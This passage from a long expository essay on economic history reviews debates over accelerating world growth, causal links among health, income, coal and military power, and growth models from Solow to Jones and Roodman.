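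Christiano and Garfinkel still disagreed about how much the period from 10,000 BCE to 1500 mattered. Christiano expected growth to change after a certain number of doublings rather than a certain number of years. In his view, those 11,500 years were about as important as the 500 years that followed, or as all the time before farming, so they provided only about a third of the evidence for choosing between steady acceleration and a series of growth modes. He thought the better data since 1500 clearly showed acceleration. Garfinkel answered that a gradual change from a farming economy to an industrial one would also produce several centuries of acceleration. New World crops such as maize and potatoes also raised population after 1500, and he regarded their arrival as largely a one-off event.

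### S-curves and their ceilings

A different objection to accelerating curves is that every one of them must eventually level off. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argued that apparent exponentials are the early parts of S-curves (Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*). For a logistic curve with size y and ceiling K, the exponential that matches its early growth is too high by the proportion

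y/(K − y)

When a logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is 15% too high. Modis thought most people would notice a gap of that size. Until then, a quantity could appear to be growing exponentially even if it had only about a sevenfold rise left.

A single logistic curve cannot fit the whole population record. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start, but Yakovenko notes that population growth sped up after 3000 BCE. Modis fitted population since 1900 by adding a logistic curve to a constant base. The total grows slowly at first, because most of it is the base, and speeds up as the logistic part becomes larger. This allows early acceleration but requires an extra constant.

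The population ceiling depends heavily on which years go into the fit. Modis's curve levels off at roughly 9 or 10 billion people when fitted to data from 1900 to 2009, but at 1.75 trillion, in about 2700, when fitted to data from year 0 to 2000. He put the uncertainty in the second figure at up to 75% either way, but even the low end, about 440 billion, is more than forty times the ceiling from the 1900 to 2009 data. He acknowledged that forecasts for 2700 were closer to fiction than to science.

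His shorter forecasts have had mixed results. An S-curve he fitted to American deaths from AIDS up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the figures for the next several years followed it closely. His internet forecasts were less accurate. He argued that use had reached its ceiling at 72% of Americans and would level off for a time at 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union. By 2024, more than 90% of Americans and about two-thirds of people worldwide were online.

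Modis also found that a logistic curve fitted American output about three times as well as an exponential one by a standard measure of error, though the logistic curve had an extra constant. He predicted that growth would slow progressively from 2013, but it has averaged about 2.4% a year since then, up from about 1.8% between 2000 and 2012.

Modis expected one S-curve to follow another, much as Rostow expected new leading sectors to replace old ones. The economic historian Anton Howes made a similar point in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. Tractors, for example, stop raising output once every farm has one, so further growth depends on other inventions. Modis added that the series must itself follow a larger S-curve and level off. He is probably right that no growth continues forever, but the ceiling may be seven times today's level or several hundred times, so it is little help in predicting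 the next few decades.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would begin by stating how wrong each figure might be. Estimates of world population in year 0 may be off by a factor of two, whereas today's population is known to within a few per cent. Models also need to separate errors in the estimates from real events such as plagues, because only real events affect later growth. Many old estimates were filled in by drawing a smooth line between better-known dates, so they should not count as independent observations.

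The comparison would also need a penalty for extra constants. One common method, the Bayesian information criterion, gives each model the score

q·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

where q is the number of constants, n is the number of observations and L is the probability of the data under the best version of the model. The lower score wins. With the 37 periods in Kremer's data, three extra constants add about 10.8 to the score. A model with three growth modes would therefore have to make the data about 225 times as probable as a plain hyperbola does. This method treats the observations as independent, so for the early record it can provide only a rough guide.

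Finally, each model should forecast data that was not used to fit it. Roodman tested his own equation this way, but comparing the models requires the same test for Hanson's modes, a single break and a simple exponential. There is only one world series, so regional records could provide more cases. Christiano thought China's long population record was the most useful of those Garfinkel had considered, and expected Roodman's model to fit it better than a series of exponentials once both allowed for errors in the data.

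Recent output suggests roughly how such a test might turn out. World output grew by about 4% a year between 1950 and 2000. At that rate it would have grown 2.1-fold from 2000 to 2019, and it actually doubled. Roodman's curve, without random shocks, gives a 2.6-fold rise, even though he had used the figures for those years to fit it. But this comparison covers only one doubling, and extrapolating the earlier growth rate from 1800 would have missed the industrial revolution.

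## Do health, income, energy and military power cause one another?

Health, income, energy use and military power may have risen together because each raised the others, or because something else raised all four. To find out, researchers look for a change in one of them that the others did not cause, such as a jump in the world price of a country's main export, and then check whether the others responded. Economists call a change like this an instrument. The price jump is a good instrument for studying how income affects health only if it affects health solely through income. Critics of such studies often question whether that condition holds.

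### Income and health

The demographer Samuel Preston plotted national life expectancy against income per person in *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975). The line through the points, which economists now call the Preston curve, rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. Preston drew it for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s, and life expectancy at a given income was higher in each period than in the one before.

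A country moves along the curve of life expectancy against income as it gets richer, whereas the whole curve shifts upward when something other than income improves health. Preston attributed 75% to 90% of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to this upward shift. He thought much of the shift came from medical advances based on the germ theory of disease.

Prados de la Escosura (2022), in *Health, income, and the Preston curve*, drew new curves relating health to income for 112 countries at five dates from 1870 to 2015. As in his work on human development, he used a health index that gives more weight to gains at high life expectancies. On the 1913 curve, 1913 incomes correspond to an index of 0.065 and 1950 incomes to 0.087. The index reached 0.149 by 1950, so higher incomes account for 0.022 of the total rise of 0.084, or about 26%. He repeated the calculation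 with 1913 incomes on the 1950 curve, then averaged the two answers. He attributed the rest of the rise to medical knowledge.

| Period | Growth of health index, per year | Growth of income per person, per year | Health gain due to income | Health gain due to medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| 1913–1950 | 2.7% | 1.0% | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| 1950–1970 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
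| 1970–2015 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| 1870–2015 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 50.2% | 49.8% |

Over the whole period, income and medical knowledge each account for about half of the gain in health. Health improved fastest between 1913 and 1950, when income grew slowest. In poorer countries, where most people could not afford the new drugs, Prados de la Escosura attributes most of the improvement in those years to cheap measures such as better hygiene, which people often learned about at school.

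The split between income and knowledge is rough. For 1870 to 1913, his two calculations give income shares of about 52% and 74%. The result for 1950 to 1970 is hard to believe, since it leaves almost nothing for medical knowledge in the decades when antibiotics and DDT spread through poorer countries. This is partly because the upper end of the curve was made up of different countries in 1950 and 1970. In 1950, countries with incomes of $5,000 to $10,000 were mostly in western Europe and North America. They had better schools and more political freedom than the southern European, eastern European and Latin American countries that had reached the same incomes by 1970. Differences like these also move the curve, so "medical knowledge" in the table includes everything except income.

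Education is a possible alternative explanation for better health. Wolfgang Lutz and Endale Kebede argued in 2018 that it explains health so well that medical progress adds little to the explanation. But when Prados de la Escosura plotted health against schooling, that curve also shifted upward, meaning that health improved even at the same level of schooling. The shift was largest between 1913 and 1950.

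### Changes within countries

Preston curves compare countries that differ in many ways besides income. In *Wealthier is Healthier*, Pritchett and Summers (1996) instead followed 58 developing countries from 1960 to 1985 and tested whether infant mortality fell faster when income grew faster. Comparing each country with its own past removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as climate. Across countries, 1% higher income went with 0.71% lower infant mortality. Within countries over five-year periods, the figure was only 0.24%, or 0.19% after allowing for education.

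Income's effect on infant mortality was larger over longer periods, perhaps because investments such as sewers take years to improve health. In the long run, each 1% rise in income reduced infant mortality by an estimated 0.2% to 0.4%, so doubling income would reduce it by 13% to 24%.

An effect of that size leaves most of the fall in infant mortality unexplained. In a wider group of countries, income per person rose by an average of 71% between 1960 and 1990, and infant mortality fell by an average of 50%. The rise in income would by itself have cut infant mortality by only 10% to 19%. Individual countries varied widely. In Pakistan, income almost doubled and infant mortality fell by 36%, while in Sri Lanka, income rose by half and infant mortality fell by 72%.

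Pritchett and Summers tested whether higher income causes better health by using four instruments for income growth: changes in the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports, the share of output going into investment, the black-market premium on foreign currency, and the distortion of domestic prices by the official exchange rate. The instruments were largely unrelated to one another, yet all four produced estimates of income's effect at least as large as the simple comparison of income and health. A hidden factor that raised both income and health could explain these results only if it were related to all four instruments.

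This argument is ingenious, but the instruments were weak. Only the investment share gave a statistically significant result by itself, and that could reflect good government, which might both attract investment and run good clinics. The black-market premium failed one of the researchers' own tests, possibly because it rises sharply during unrest, which harms health directly. Trade prices are the most convincing of the four instruments, since few developing countries can influence them. They gave the largest estimate, 0.98%, but its standard error of about 0.77 is too large to rule out no effect.

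The results for life expectancy were weaker still. A 10% rise in income added about a month, and the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. The life expectancy figures for most developing countries also provided little new information, because statisticians had calculated them from infant or child mortality.

### The dispute over clean water

One way income could improve health is by paying for the pipes and treatment plants that provide clean water. American cities began to filter and chlorinate their water at different dates in the early twentieth century, so researchers can compare deaths in cities that had started with deaths in those that had not. Cutler and Miller did this for 13 cities between 1900 and 1936 in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*. They attributed nearly half of the fall in total mortality and three-quarters of the fall in infant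 mortality to clean water. In *Erratum*, they later corrected a mistake in how they had calculated such shares.

*Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022) found a much smaller effect. It studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and accounted for sewage treatment and milk rules, which cities often introduced at about the same time. Filtration cut infant mortality by 11% to 12%, and none of the other measures appeared to contribute.

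They also checked the earlier data. A Cato Institute summary of their work reports that 79 of the 410 infant death counts contained copying errors. Correcting these reduced the estimated effect on infants by two-thirds. Their own summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, reports that using Census Bureau population figures throughout halved the estimated effect on total mortality.

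In a reply also titled *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Cutler and Miller (2022) corrected the clear mistakes and agreed that the effect on infants was smaller. But they still attributed 38% of the fall in total mortality to filtration, down from 43%. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how each team treats plants that opened partway through a year, and from population figures that neither can establish precisely. The smaller effect on infants is therefore more certain than either team's estimate for the whole population.

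Even if clean water greatly reduced deaths, income would not be the only cause, because cities also had to know that water carried disease, and some treatments were cheap. In a related study, Anderson and colleagues found that chlorination cut deaths among Black infants by 9% but had no detectable effect on deaths among white infants, possibly because Black families were less able to boil or disinfect their water.

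Public health campaigns explain little of the fall in tuberculosis deaths, which dropped from 194 per 100,000 Americans in 1900 to 71 in 1930. State sanatoriums reduced deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs by only about 4%. Anderson and colleagues suspect that better living conditions and nutrition explain most of the fall in urban mortality, which would strengthen the case that rising incomes improved health. They admit that this is an educated guess, and their data begin when the decline was already well under way.

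### Health and income

Better health could raise income. Healthy adults can work harder, healthy children learn more, and people who expect to live longer have more reason to study and save. But when fewer people die, more people must share the same land and machines.

In *Disease and Development* (2007), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson studied the worldwide spread of treatments such as penicillin and DDT from the 1940s. Poorer countries received these treatments from abroad, so their own economic growth had not produced them. Countries with high death rates from malaria, tuberculosis and other treatable diseases in 1940 stood to gain most. Acemoglu and Johnson used each country's 1940 death rates from these diseases, and the date when each treatment became available, to predict how far its mortality would fall. They then used the predicted fall as an instrument for life expectancy.

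"Disease and Development" (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2007) found that a 1% rise in life expectancy increased population by 1.7% to 2%. Total output rose much less, so income per person did not increase. The paper's main estimate was that each 1% rise in life expectancy had lowered income per person by about 1.3% by 1980.

A simple model can account for about half of that fall. Suppose land and capital earn a third of national income and their quantity stays fixed. Then

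growth in output per worker = ⅔ × growth in each worker's effectiveness − ⅓ × growth in the number of workers

If the workforce grows by 2% and workers become no more effective, output per worker falls by about 0.7%. Better health would have to make each worker 1% more effective to offset that fall. If Kremer was right that more people produce more ideas, a larger population might eventually raise income, but a study covering four decades could miss most of that effect.

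David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink disputed Acemoglu and Johnson's result in *Disease and Development Revisited* (2014). Acemoglu and Johnson had assumed that a country's health in 1940 did not affect its later growth. But the countries with the worst health in 1940 also had the largest health gains afterwards. If sickly children in 1940 became less productive workers in 1960, Acemoglu and Johnson would have wrongly attributed the slow growth to the improvement in health. Once Bloom and colleagues allowed for life expectancy in 1940, they no longer found a negative effect of better health on growth.

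Acemoglu and Johnson replied with data going back to 1900, which let them control for earlier health in other ways, and again found no positive effect on income per person. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the countries with poor health in 1940 were mostly the same ones that made large health gains afterward. The study is therefore better evidence against a large, rapid benefit to income than it is evidence of harm.

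Prados de la Escosura's health index grew by 2.6% a year between 1929 and 1933 and by 1.8% a year between 1933 and 1938, before most of the new drugs existed, so the episode that Acemoglu and Johnson studied was only part of the century's improvement in health. This does not invalidate their comparison, since they checked that their predicted fall in mortality was unrelated to changes in life expectancy before 1940. But health gains from hygiene and schooling might have affected income differently from gains due to drugs.

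The timing of world growth is consistent with better health raising incomes after a delay. The fastest health gains, between 1913 and 1950, came just before the fastest income growth, between 1950 and 1970. But postwar reconstruction and the revival of trade explain that growth equally well.

Evidence on individual workers gives more support to the idea that better health raises income. A survey of the American South around 1910 found that about 40% of school-age children had hookworm, an intestinal parasite that causes anaemia and tiredness. A campaign funded by the Rockefeller family then treated many of them. In *Evidence from Hookworm Eradication in the American South*, Hoyt Bleakley (2007) compared badly infected areas with less infected ones. School attendance and literacy rose more in the badly infected areas, and people who grew up there after the campaign earned more as adults. He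 estimated that infection throughout childhood reduced adult earnings by about 40%.

Roodman later reanalysed the hookworm data with fuller census records and found that the earnings gap between areas with more and less hookworm had been closing for decades, with no clear change when the campaign arrived. Bleakley's malaria findings are harder to attribute to a long-standing trend, because they cover campaigns at different times, around 1920 in the United States and around 1955 in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. In all four countries, people born in malarial regions after the campaign earned more as adults, relative to people from healthier regions, than earlier generations had.

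These studies and Acemoglu and Johnson's can both be right. Hookworm weakens children but rarely kills them, so treating it makes workers more productive without adding many people. Curing a deadly disease makes workers more productive but also adds many people, so its effect on national income depends partly on how soon families start having fewer children. Birth rates in many poor countries were still high when Acemoglu and Johnson's main study period ended in 1980.

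### Energy and output

The historian E. A. Wrigley argued in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) that growth before coal was limited because nearly all energy came from plants, which needed land. Making more iron meant giving up fields or forest. Coal removed this limit by supplying energy that plants had stored over millions of years.

Wrigley calculated how much woodland would have been needed each year to replace England's coal. The figure was 4.3 million acres in 1750, about 13% of the country's area. By 1800 it was 11.2 million acres, or 35%, and by 1850 it was 48.1 million acres, about one and a half times the area of England. On these figures, the economy of 1850 could not have run on English wood. He considered coal necessary for sustained growth but not sufficient, since a country could have coal and still fail to industrialize.

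England had an energy advantage before steam power. O'Brien points to its fertile soils and lush grass, which supported an exceptionally large number of horses, cattle and sheep by the early seventeenth century. These animals supplied power and fertilizer as well as food and wool.

In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (2021), Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared the growth of European cities near coalfields with that of cities farther away, before and after coal-powered technology became available. People may have searched harder for coal near thriving cities, so they used distance to rocks from the Carboniferous period, when most of Europe's coal formed, as an instrument for distance to coalfields. Cities near coal grew faster from 1800 onward. They estimated that coal explained at least 60% of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900, and the result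 held when they excluded British cities.

Later economic growth could hardly have affected the geology, so this is strong evidence that coal affected where industry developed. It is weaker evidence about total output, because a city near a coalfield might grow by attracting people who would otherwise have moved to another city, and a larger population is not necessarily richer.

Gregory Clark and David Jacks doubted that coal mattered much in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007). They compiled coal prices and the rents that mine operators paid landowners. If coal in the ground had been scarce and essential, landowners could have charged a great deal for it. The rents were so small that Clark and Jacks thought England's coal reserves had added almost nothing to its income. They also found that output rose mainly because demand grew, not because mining improved, and that miners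 could have produced much more before 1760 if demand had been higher.

Low rents can also mean that coal was plentiful. Water is cheap where it is plentiful, yet no city could manage without it. Rents also don't measure what engineers learned by using coal. The first commercial steam engines pumped water out of mines, where fuel was so cheap that even a very inefficient engine was worth running. Clark and Jacks make a good case that a growing economy raised demand for coal, but we cannot conclude from their rent data that the economy would have grown just as much without it.

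### Military power, technology and war

Philip Hoffman, an economic historian, argued in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that European rulers competed in something like a tournament. They fought frequent wars for glory and territory, could raise large sums in taxes, and spent heavily on guns and ships. They learned from each war what worked, and their rivals copied it. China invented gunpowder, but its rulers often faced nomadic horsemen, against whom early guns were less useful, and went long periods without a serious rival.

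Hoffman's evidence includes falling prices for weapons and rising productivity among soldiers. By his estimate, the firepower of a French infantryman grew by about 1.5% a year between 1600 and 1750, or roughly ninefold overall. Hardly any part of the civilian economy improved as fast then. His account explains why European armies became so effective long before 1800, but rapid improvement in weapons did not produce rapid income growth during those 150 years.

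Military spending may have helped the economy in other ways. O'Brien regards Britain's massive investment in its navy as good value because it promoted foreign trade. But part of Britain's gain was probably a loss to rival countries, so it explains less of the rise in world income.

The Second World War offers better evidence that military research can stimulate invention. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced inventions funded by the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which supported work on radar and penicillin, among many other projects. Places that received more of its funding produced more patents until at least the 1970s and gained more high-technology firms and jobs. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the fields the office had supported.

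Officials gave many wartime research contracts to leading laboratories, which might have prospered anyway. To account for this, Gross and Sampat compared the same places and fields before and after the war. Even if some places gained, the country may not have invented more in total than it would have if the same scientists had worked on civilian projects. Some wartime research did benefit civilians. For example, it helped companies mass-produce penicillin, which later saved many civilian lives.

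War also destroys wealth. Mokyr (2017) argues in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* that this was one of the main reasons growth kept stopping before the industrial revolution. The southern Netherlands became very prosperous in the early sixteenth century, then suffered from Spanish soldiers and heavy taxes. War devastated southern Germany in the seventeenth century after considerable growth. The Dutch Republic avoided conquest, but defending itself left it with a huge national debt that helped to end its growth in the eighteenth century.

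In several of these cases, prosperity attracted attack. China's growth under the Song dynasty made it a tempting target for its well-armed neighbours. Rising income could therefore lead to war, which pushed income back down, creating a feedback loop that held back growth.

The loop weakened after the industrial revolution. Mokyr observes that the wars and political disasters after 1914 did little lasting damage to world growth, whereas the Thirty Years' War set Germany back for much longer. He argues that modern growth depends on knowledge, which is hard to destroy once many people have it in print. Japan's recovery supports this. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that most Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War regained their relative size within about 15 years. But the wars after 1914 left most people and knowledge intact, so they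 are a poor guide to recovery from a large nuclear war.

### Useful knowledge as a common cause

Kuznets attributed modern growth to useful knowledge, and Mokyr explains in more detail how this could work. Before about 1750, people often knew that a technique worked without knowing why. They made iron without metallurgy and practised medicine without microbiology. Inventions usually came from luck, intuition or long experience, and they tended not to improve much afterwards because nobody understood them well enough. From the eighteenth century, inventors increasingly used scientific findings, mathematics and careful experiments.

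The same methods helped in different fields. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 depended on the previous century's discovery of atmospheric pressure. Better microscopes and laboratory techniques made the germ theory of disease possible. Engineers applied chemistry to gas lighting, and armies later applied it to explosives.

Cotton, Britain's leading sector, is a problem for this explanation because most of the new textile machines required little science, as Mokyr accepts. He quotes the historian Donald Cardwell's view that nothing in them would have puzzled Archimedes. Several famous inventors of the period had little or no formal training. Science became much more important to industry later, so it explains the persistence of growth better than its beginning.

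Knowledge may have raised both health and income, or health and income may have raised each other. If knowledge were the only cause, income from an export boom would not improve health, because the boom adds nothing to medical knowledge. Pritchett and Summers found that such income probably does improve health, though their estimate from trade prices alone was imprecise. If income were the main cause of better health, health should not have improved so much between 1913 and 1950, when income grew slowly. Together, these results favour a mixed explanation, in which knowledge raised both income and health, and higher income improved health further.

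Measuring knowledge directly would help, instead of using the term for whatever income leaves unexplained. Researchers could record when each country adopted particular practices, such as boiling water for infants or isolating the sick, and check whether health improved soon afterwards at every level of income. The studies of water treatment do this for one practice in one country. Without such records, the knowledge explanation risks becoming too flexible to test. Metallurgy, microbiology and nuclear physics advanced at different times, so a supporter could match almost any pattern of growth to one of them.

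If wealth, longer lives or military spending produce more research, knowledge is itself part of a feedback loop. Gross and Sampat's findings suggest that war can at least redirect research. Practical machines have also led to new science. In 1824, after watching a steam engine at work, the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the essay that founded thermodynamics. The Wright brothers' flight in 1903 encouraged physicists to work out the theory of wings, which designers then used to build better aircraft.

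### Evidence for each link

The table gives the main links, with the size of each where a study provides one.

| Link | Sign | Approximate size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income to health | Positive | Doubling income cuts infant mortality by 13% to 24% | Moderate |
| Medical knowledge to health | Positive | Perhaps half of the world's health gain since 1870 | Good for the direction, weak for the size |
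| Longer life to income per person | Disputed | From a 1.3% loss for each 1% of added life expectancy to a possible gain | Weak |
| Childhood health to adult earnings | Positive | Up to 40% lower earnings after long hookworm infection | Moderate; the hookworm figure is disputed |
| Coal to city growth | Positive | At least 60% of European city growth from 1750 to 1900 | Good for where cities grew, weak for total output |
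| Economic growth to coal use | Positive | Main reason English coal output rose; no precise figure | Moderate |
| Military research to invention | Positive | More patents in funded places until at least the 1970s | Moderate, from one war |
| War to income | Negative | Lasting damage in several regions before 1800, usually temporary after 1914 | Good for the direction |
| Income to military power | Positive | No reliable figure | Good for the direction |
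| Science to technology, and technology to science | Positive | No reliable figure | Moderate, from individual cases |

None of these studies establishes that any two of health, income, energy and military power cause each other. Income and health come closest to having been tested in both directions, but the link from longer life to income is the most disputed in the table. If a 10% rise in income adds only about a month of life, that link would also have to be very strong for the feedback to matter much.

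Evidence supports causation in both directions between energy use and economic output, but it comes from researchers who disagree about how much coal contributed to growth. Clark and Jacks found that growth increased demand for coal but argued that coal did little for growth, while Fernihough and O'Rourke found that coal made cities grow. If each side is right about the link it supports, energy use and output could plausibly have reinforced each other, but nobody has measured both links together.

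The clearest complete causal loop is between science and technology. The steam engine relied on earlier discoveries about air pressure, and watching a steam engine led Carnot to thermodynamics. According to Mokyr, Carnot's work then attracted the interest of British builders of large steam engines. This example comes from one important industry and does not show how much the loop added to income growth.

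## Growth models: when a feedback loop accelerates

A complete feedback loop can still fade out. If better technology pays for more research, and research improves technology, the outcome depends on how much each round adds to the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a simple equation:

dA/dt = c·A^r

This is the growth equation from the first section, with A for the level of technology, c for the constant and r equal to 1 + B. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and hyperbolic if r is above 1. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. With r at 0.5, it halves each time A quadruples.

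Economists' growth models are largely attempts to work out r from assumptions about people, machines and ideas.

### Solow's steady growth

In earlier growth theories, each machine needed a fixed number of workers. If capital grew slightly faster than the workforce, machines stood idle, and if it grew slightly more slowly, unemployment kept rising. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the economist Robert Solow removed this instability by letting firms vary the number of machines per worker.

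In his model, people invest a constant share s of output, and the workforce grows at a constant rate n. If k is capital per worker and f(k) is output per worker, then

dk/dt = s·f(k) − n·k

The first term is new investment per worker, and the second is the investment needed to equip additional workers. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, so the first term flattens as k rises while the second keeps climbing. Capital per worker therefore settles where the two are equal. From then on, total output grows only as fast as the workforce, so output per worker stops growing.

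Investing a larger share of income raises growth only for a time. In a standard version of the model, with capital earning a third of income, doubling the investment share eventually raises output per worker by 41%. In this model, the jump in investment that Rostow treated as the sign of a take-off would explain only a small part of the 14-fold rise in world income per person since 1820.

Lasting growth in income requires better technology. Solow let technology improve at a constant rate g and did not try to explain why it improved. If capital earns a share a of income, output per worker then grows at g/(1 − a), because higher output also pays for more machines. With g at 1% and a at one-third, the result is 1.5% a year. (Solow printed a lower rate, but it does not follow from his own equation for capital.)

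Roodman points out that Solow's model produces steady growth because Solow assumed that technology improves at a steady rate. The assumption also implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves, which is hard to believe of societies that spend more on research as they get richer.

Near the end of the paper, Solow described a version of his model in which an economy can take off. In this version, population shrinks when income per person is very low, grows when it is higher, and grows more slowly when it is higher still. The economy can then have a stable low income, with a threshold above it. After a small burst of investment, income per person falls back to the low level, but a burst large enough to push it past the threshold starts a self-sustaining rise. Solow published this in the same year Rostow introduced the term "take-off".

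### When output pays for technology

Paul Romer and other economists later built growth models that explain technological change. Romer gave the example of iron oxide, which people had used as a pigment a century earlier and which manufacturers in his day put on plastic tape to record video. The instructions for using the same material had improved. Any number of people can follow the same instructions at once, as with the plough in Kremer's argument. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains that this property closely links models based on ideas to increasing returns, which means that doubling every input, including ideas, more than doubles output.

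Roodman shows the effect with a simple example. Labour, capital, skills, technology and output all start at 1 unit. In each generation, each of the four inputs gains as many units as the economy produces, so in the first they all go from 1 to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. In the next generation each input gains 4 units, going from 2 to 6. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. The table continues his rule for one more generation.

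| Generation | Labour, capital and skills, each | Technology | Output | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 9-fold |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 1,764 | 49-fold |

If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation, which is exponential growth. Investing in technology as well makes growth superexponential.

Output in the example still never becomes infinite, because each round takes a whole generation. Roodman makes the same point about real innovations, which take time to spread. His equations reach infinity only because they assume that progress comes in infinitely small steps that everyone adopts at once. Ord adds that some equations produce faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity at a finite date. Evidence that growth has accelerated therefore does not by itself establish that it was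 hyperbolic.

Roodman also simulated a fuller model, in which machines wear out, people die and each advance makes the next one harder. Two runs began with the same population, but capital, skills and technology each started at 0.03117 units in one and 0.03107 in the other, a difference of about 0.3%. The first economy barely changed for centuries and then exploded around 1800. The second never escaped poverty, because its losses outweighed its investment. Roodman had picked the higher starting value so that the explosion would come around 1800, so the model did not predict that date.

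He then added natural resources, a stock that sunlight slowly replenishes and economic activity uses up. Resources start out plentiful, and their slow growth makes the take-off happen a thousand years earlier. The expanding economy then uses them up much faster than sunlight restores them, and both resources and output collapse.

This collapse depends on the assumption that each unit of output does a fixed amount of damage, whereas real societies can switch to cleaner energy or protect their water. Roodman therefore took the result as a sign that accelerating economies are unstable, not as a forecast. The model does show that the same feedback can produce a take-off without leading to endless growth.

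### Researchers and the difficulty of new ideas

Romer's theory had a problem with recent history. In its simplest form, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that the records of industrialized countries contradicted this prediction, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation, in the form that Ord gives, is

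dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that measures how productive they are. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 68%. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find ideas as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

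growth of A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

For this rate to stay constant, L^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, L^λ grows at λn, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

long-run growth of A = λn/β

The economy moves towards this rate. If technology grows faster, the research workforce doesn't expand quickly enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the expanding workforce more than offsets that difficulty, and growth speeds up.

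For example, suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, λ is 1 and β is 3.1. Technology then grows by about 1.3% a year and doubles in about 55 years. During that time, the number of researchers must rise 8.6-fold to keep technology's percentage growth rate from falling. If their number stopped growing, technology would still improve, but each doubling would take 8.6 times as long as the last, so a doubling that took 50 years would be followed by one that took about 430.

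The value of 3.1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied research productivity in the American economy as a whole and in particular industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews this work alongside other studies and concludes that improvements in most fields require more and more research.

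Some economists instead explain the national figures by growth in the number of products. A larger economy has more products, so a larger research workforce may have no more people working on each one. Growth could then continue with a constant population. Moore's law suggests this explanation is incomplete, because chip researchers were improving a single type of product and still needed far more people to maintain the same pace. But chips are only one industry, and a mixture of both explanations could fit the national figures.

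Jones's equation also has to account for steady growth in the United States. According to Roodman, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person averaged 1.7% a year. If researchers had remained a constant share of the population, long-run growth should have fallen by about three-quarters. But the share of people doing research rose, as did education. Jones (2002) notes in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that many models predict such increases would make growth accelerate. In his equation, the rising research share can offset the drag from slower population growth.

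That balance cannot last, because if 1% of people do research and the share rises by 3% a year, everyone would be a researcher in about 156 years. The share must stop rising long before then, and after that growth will depend on the size of the population.

### Fewer children

Before the demographic transition, population depended on technology. In Kremer's example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supported about 3% more people, so population was proportional to A³. If inventors were a constant share of the population, Jones's equation becomes

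dA/dt ∝ A^(1+3λ−β)

Growth accelerates if 3λ is greater than β. With λ at 1, β must be below 3, and the modern American estimate of 3.1 is just above that. Nobody has measured β for ancient farming, where ideas may have been much easier to find, so we cannot use the equation to determine whether growth accelerated before 1800.

After the transition, better technology no longer leads to more people, so the 3λ drops out and the exponent becomes 1 − β. Because this is below 1, the loop can no longer accelerate, and growth slows unless something else increases the amount of research.

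The economist Oded Galor developed a theory with David Weil to explain why families changed. In this theory, techniques at first improved so slowly that parents gained little by educating their children, and they used extra food to raise more of them. Larger populations produced more ideas, and technology began to change faster. Educated workers coped better with new techniques, so parents put more into schooling and had fewer children. Roodman notes that spending on education in this theory depends on how fast technology changes, not on how advanced it is.

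The theory explains stagnation, industrialization and smaller families with one set of causes. France fits the theory less well, because its birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before England's, although England industrialized first. Changing religious beliefs or inheritance customs may have mattered more in France than the demand for skills.

Whether Roodman's own model explodes also depends on family size. Its economy can keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, because growing output funds more of every input, including people. With his illustrative settings, the model can explode unless each doubling of technology cuts what a given research budget achieves by a factor of more than 512. He estimated a factor of about eight from the American data for 1930 to 2015 that Bloom and colleagues used.

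Suppose instead that population growth does not depend on the economy, which has been roughly true since families stopped having more children when their incomes rose. In his equations, the economy then explodes only if the factor is below about three. At a factor of eight, it settles into steady growth, with output rising about 2.1 times as fast as population. Population growth of 1% a year would give output growth of about 2.1%, or 1.1% per person. Without population growth, steady growth would also end.

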